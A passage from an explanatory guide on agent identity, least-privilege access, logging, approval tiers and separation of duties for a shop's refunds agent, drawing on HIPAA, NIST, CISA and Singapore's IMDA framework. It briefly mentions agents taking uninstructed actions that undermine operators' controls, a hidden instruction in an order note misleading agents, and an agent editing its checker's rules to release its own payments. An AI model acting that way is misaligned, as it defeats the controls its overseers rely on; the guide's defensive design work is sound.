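- review them at intervals that the shop justifies with a risk analysis, and have management confirm that they are still appropriate

These requirements apply when someone grants an account its permissions, which the account may then use without further approval. Granting limited permissions fits the standard well, but a general administrator key would fail the requirement for least privilege even if a person approved every use.

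The standard is stricter when a person logs in with an account meant for a program. The shop must prevent this unless the circumstances are exceptional. If the shop allows such a login, management must explicitly approve it and limit it to the time needed, and the shop must confirm who the person is and trace every action to them. A developer would need management's approval to use the refunds agent's account to fix a stuck payment, although the agent doesn't need that approval to use the account itself.

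Log entries must identify the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, the result and the data or system affected. The shop must use automated tools to review the most important logs at least once a day. It must also keep logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. A shop that runs this review at 09:00 each day would comply without seeing overnight activity as it happens.

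### The HIPAA security rule

The security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the contractors that handle electronic patient records for them. It doesn't cover the shop, but it would cover a clinic whose agent read the appointments database overnight and sent reminders to patients.

The rule requires the clinic to limit access to "persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights. Its drafters therefore expected programs to have access of their own, under rights that someone had granted beforehand. The clinic must also:

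- give each user a unique name or number
- verify the identity of any person or entity that seeks access
- have audit controls, meaning mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing patient records
- regularly review the records of that activity

None of these duties requires a person to approve each retrieval. A bounded grant to read the next day's appointments could comply, as could any tier that involves approval. The rule on audit controls doesn't specify what a log must contain, so the clinic has to decide what to record based on its own risk assessment.

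If the agent used a nurse's login, the log would attribute the agent's reads to the nurse under any tier, even if she approved every read. In *Back to the Future*, NIST makes the same criticism of credential sharing in general. It singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that need non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough to stop someone from later denying an action. An agent that runs under its user's local account weakens that evidence, because it may act without the user's full understanding or consent.

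The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the security rule in January 2025, so a clinic should check which version is in force before it deploys an agent.

### Guidance from NIST, CISA and Singapore

Government guidance on agents is more specific than these laws, but a private company doesn't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it to.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, sets out NIST's ten principles for the identity of business and consumer agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and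 revocable. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter, and people should be involved "when the stakes rise".

That last phrase describes risk-based approval better than per-access approval, and it fits NIST's earlier warning about consent fatigue. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which supports limits outside the model. Organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings, and the data and tools it can use. A bounded grant for 20 small refunds could therefore be consistent with the tenets, but the general payments key would conflict with minimal access.

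NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every tenet. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans a practice guide with working examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites comments on the project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.)

NIST also points out that an agent could ask a user for their password during a task and then act as that user. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets agents request more information from users mid-task, but its documentation warns against collecting sensitive information this way. A deployer that adds approval prompts should make sure users can only answer the question and cannot enter credentials.

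A deployer can assign distinct identities most easily when it knows whom the agent serves. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes much the same distinction as Li in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as the refunds agent, acts under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's as well.

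In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). It lists reduced accountability among the risks and, A&O Shearman reports, recommends beginning with lower-risk tasks and building in security controls from the start.

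According to Apostolu, in *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, the guidance also warns of gaps in activity records and of privilege creep, the gradual build-up of permissions nobody removes. It advises organisations to limit agents' access to sensitive resources and to manage agents under their existing security processes. Apostolu works for Okta, which sells identity software, but following this advice doesn't require buying any. For the first month, the shop could have the agent only draft refunds while the finance manager pays them. It could then give the agent a payments credential with a low cap. Human approval would then be a stage in the rollout, as in Microsoft's advice for new uses of its agent.

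NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have also issued ten practices for responding to incidents in which agents take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls. They include shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices are voluntary and apply to developers of frontier models during training and evaluation, so the shop has no duty to follow them.

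Singapore offers the most guidance on when an agent should ask for approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It tells organisations to define significant checkpoints that need a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, from the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

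The framework describes four levels of human involvement, which correspond roughly to the oversight tiers. The last column shows how each level applies to a typical night for the refunds agent, using the earlier rule that holds three of its 20 refunds.

| IMDA's level | When a person approves | Closest tier | Requests a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every step | Per-access approval | 61 |
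| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | Risk-based approval | 20 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Risk-based approval | 3 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the work later | Bounded grant | 0 |

The shop still has to decide what counts as a significant checkpoint. An $84 refund is hard to recover once the customer has it, so a strict reader would call it irreversible and require approval for all 20, while a reader who gave more weight to the stakes would require it for only three. The framework allows either choice. It also calls for regular audits of whether human oversight still works, which the shop could do with the planted false refunds described earlier, and for agents' actions to be traceable through identity management and access controls.

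### When whoever proposes a payment may not release it

Separation of duties, an old accounting rule, can require a person to approve every refund, however small. It divides a transaction so that nobody can both start and complete a false payment. In its common form, whoever proposes a payment may not release it.

US law requires this only indirectly. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation is a standing rule, much like the refunds agent's limits, so the statute doesn't require anyone to approve each payment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to report on them.

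Whether a company must separate duties depends on the controls it chooses. Most US listed companies assess themselves against a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies. Under that framework, management should separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, adopt alternative controls. A privately owned shop has no legal duty to make this assessment, although its own policy, its bank or a future buyer might require the same discipline.

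Suppose a listed company owns the shop and relies on the rule as one of its main controls over payments. The refunds agent both chooses each refund and sends it to the payments service, so it breaks the rule with its first $84 refund.

The company adopted the rule so that it could trust its payment records without working out the risk of every job separately, and its auditor relies on the control too. The rule therefore applies to the capped agent even though, on the earlier figures, asking for approval once a night costs $730 a year and averts an expected loss of $73. If the auditor finds that the control doesn't operate for refunds, the company has to repair it or show that another control covers the same risk. The low value of the refunds might make the failure less serious, but the agent would still be breaking company policy.

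Some arrangements that involve a person's approval don't satisfy the rule, and one that involves no approval at the time might.

| Arrangement | Who releases the refund | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded grant, with the payments credential available to the agent | The agent | No |
| Session approval at 18:00, before the agent reads the orders | The agent | No, because the manager hasn't seen the refunds |
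| Approval of refunds above $150 only | The agent, for the smaller ones | Only if the rule exempts small payments |
| Approval of an exact list of refunds | The finance manager | Yes |
| A separate program checks each refund and pays it | The program | Possibly, if the company and its auditor accept an automated control |

Under the last arrangement, the agent has no access to a payments credential and can only submit proposals to the separate program, which has its own. The program checks that the order exists, the refund goes to the card used for the purchase, the amount doesn't exceed the price, and the order hasn't already been refunded. If any check fails, it rejects the proposal. Like the gateway that enforces a bounded grant, it never reads the order notes.

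COSO's allowance for alternative controls supports this arrangement, as does AS 2201, the US auditing standard on internal control. AS 2201 notes that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure, and it lets auditors build on earlier tests of such a control if they can establish that the program hasn't changed. But if the company's written rule specifies "a second employee", the program can't satisfy it, and the company would have to change the rule before relying on the program.

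The program would also have to be independent of the agent. If the agent could edit the program's rules or the order records the program checks, it would in effect release its own payments. A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for the program, because if both agents used the same model and read the same order note, one hidden instruction could mislead both.

Even an independent program can verify only what the records contain. It stops any refund to a thief's card, but if five customers falsely claim that their parcels arrived damaged and request refunds to their own cards, it pays them all. A manager who had seen the same claim from the same address twice that month might have refused. The company could have the program pay the refunds it can verify from the records and send damage claims to the manager in the morning.

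The people who maintain the software need the same separation. If the finance manager can change both the agent's limits and the program's checks, she can arrange a false payment to herself without anyone's help. One team should therefore control the agent and another the program, and nobody should be able to put their own rule change into effect. Thakker recommends a similar division for infrastructure agents in his interview with Help Net Security. He says that such an agent may open a change and run the plan, but that applying the change should require the same review as a person's change. At the shop, a person would have to approve rule changes a few times a year instead of 20 refunds a night.
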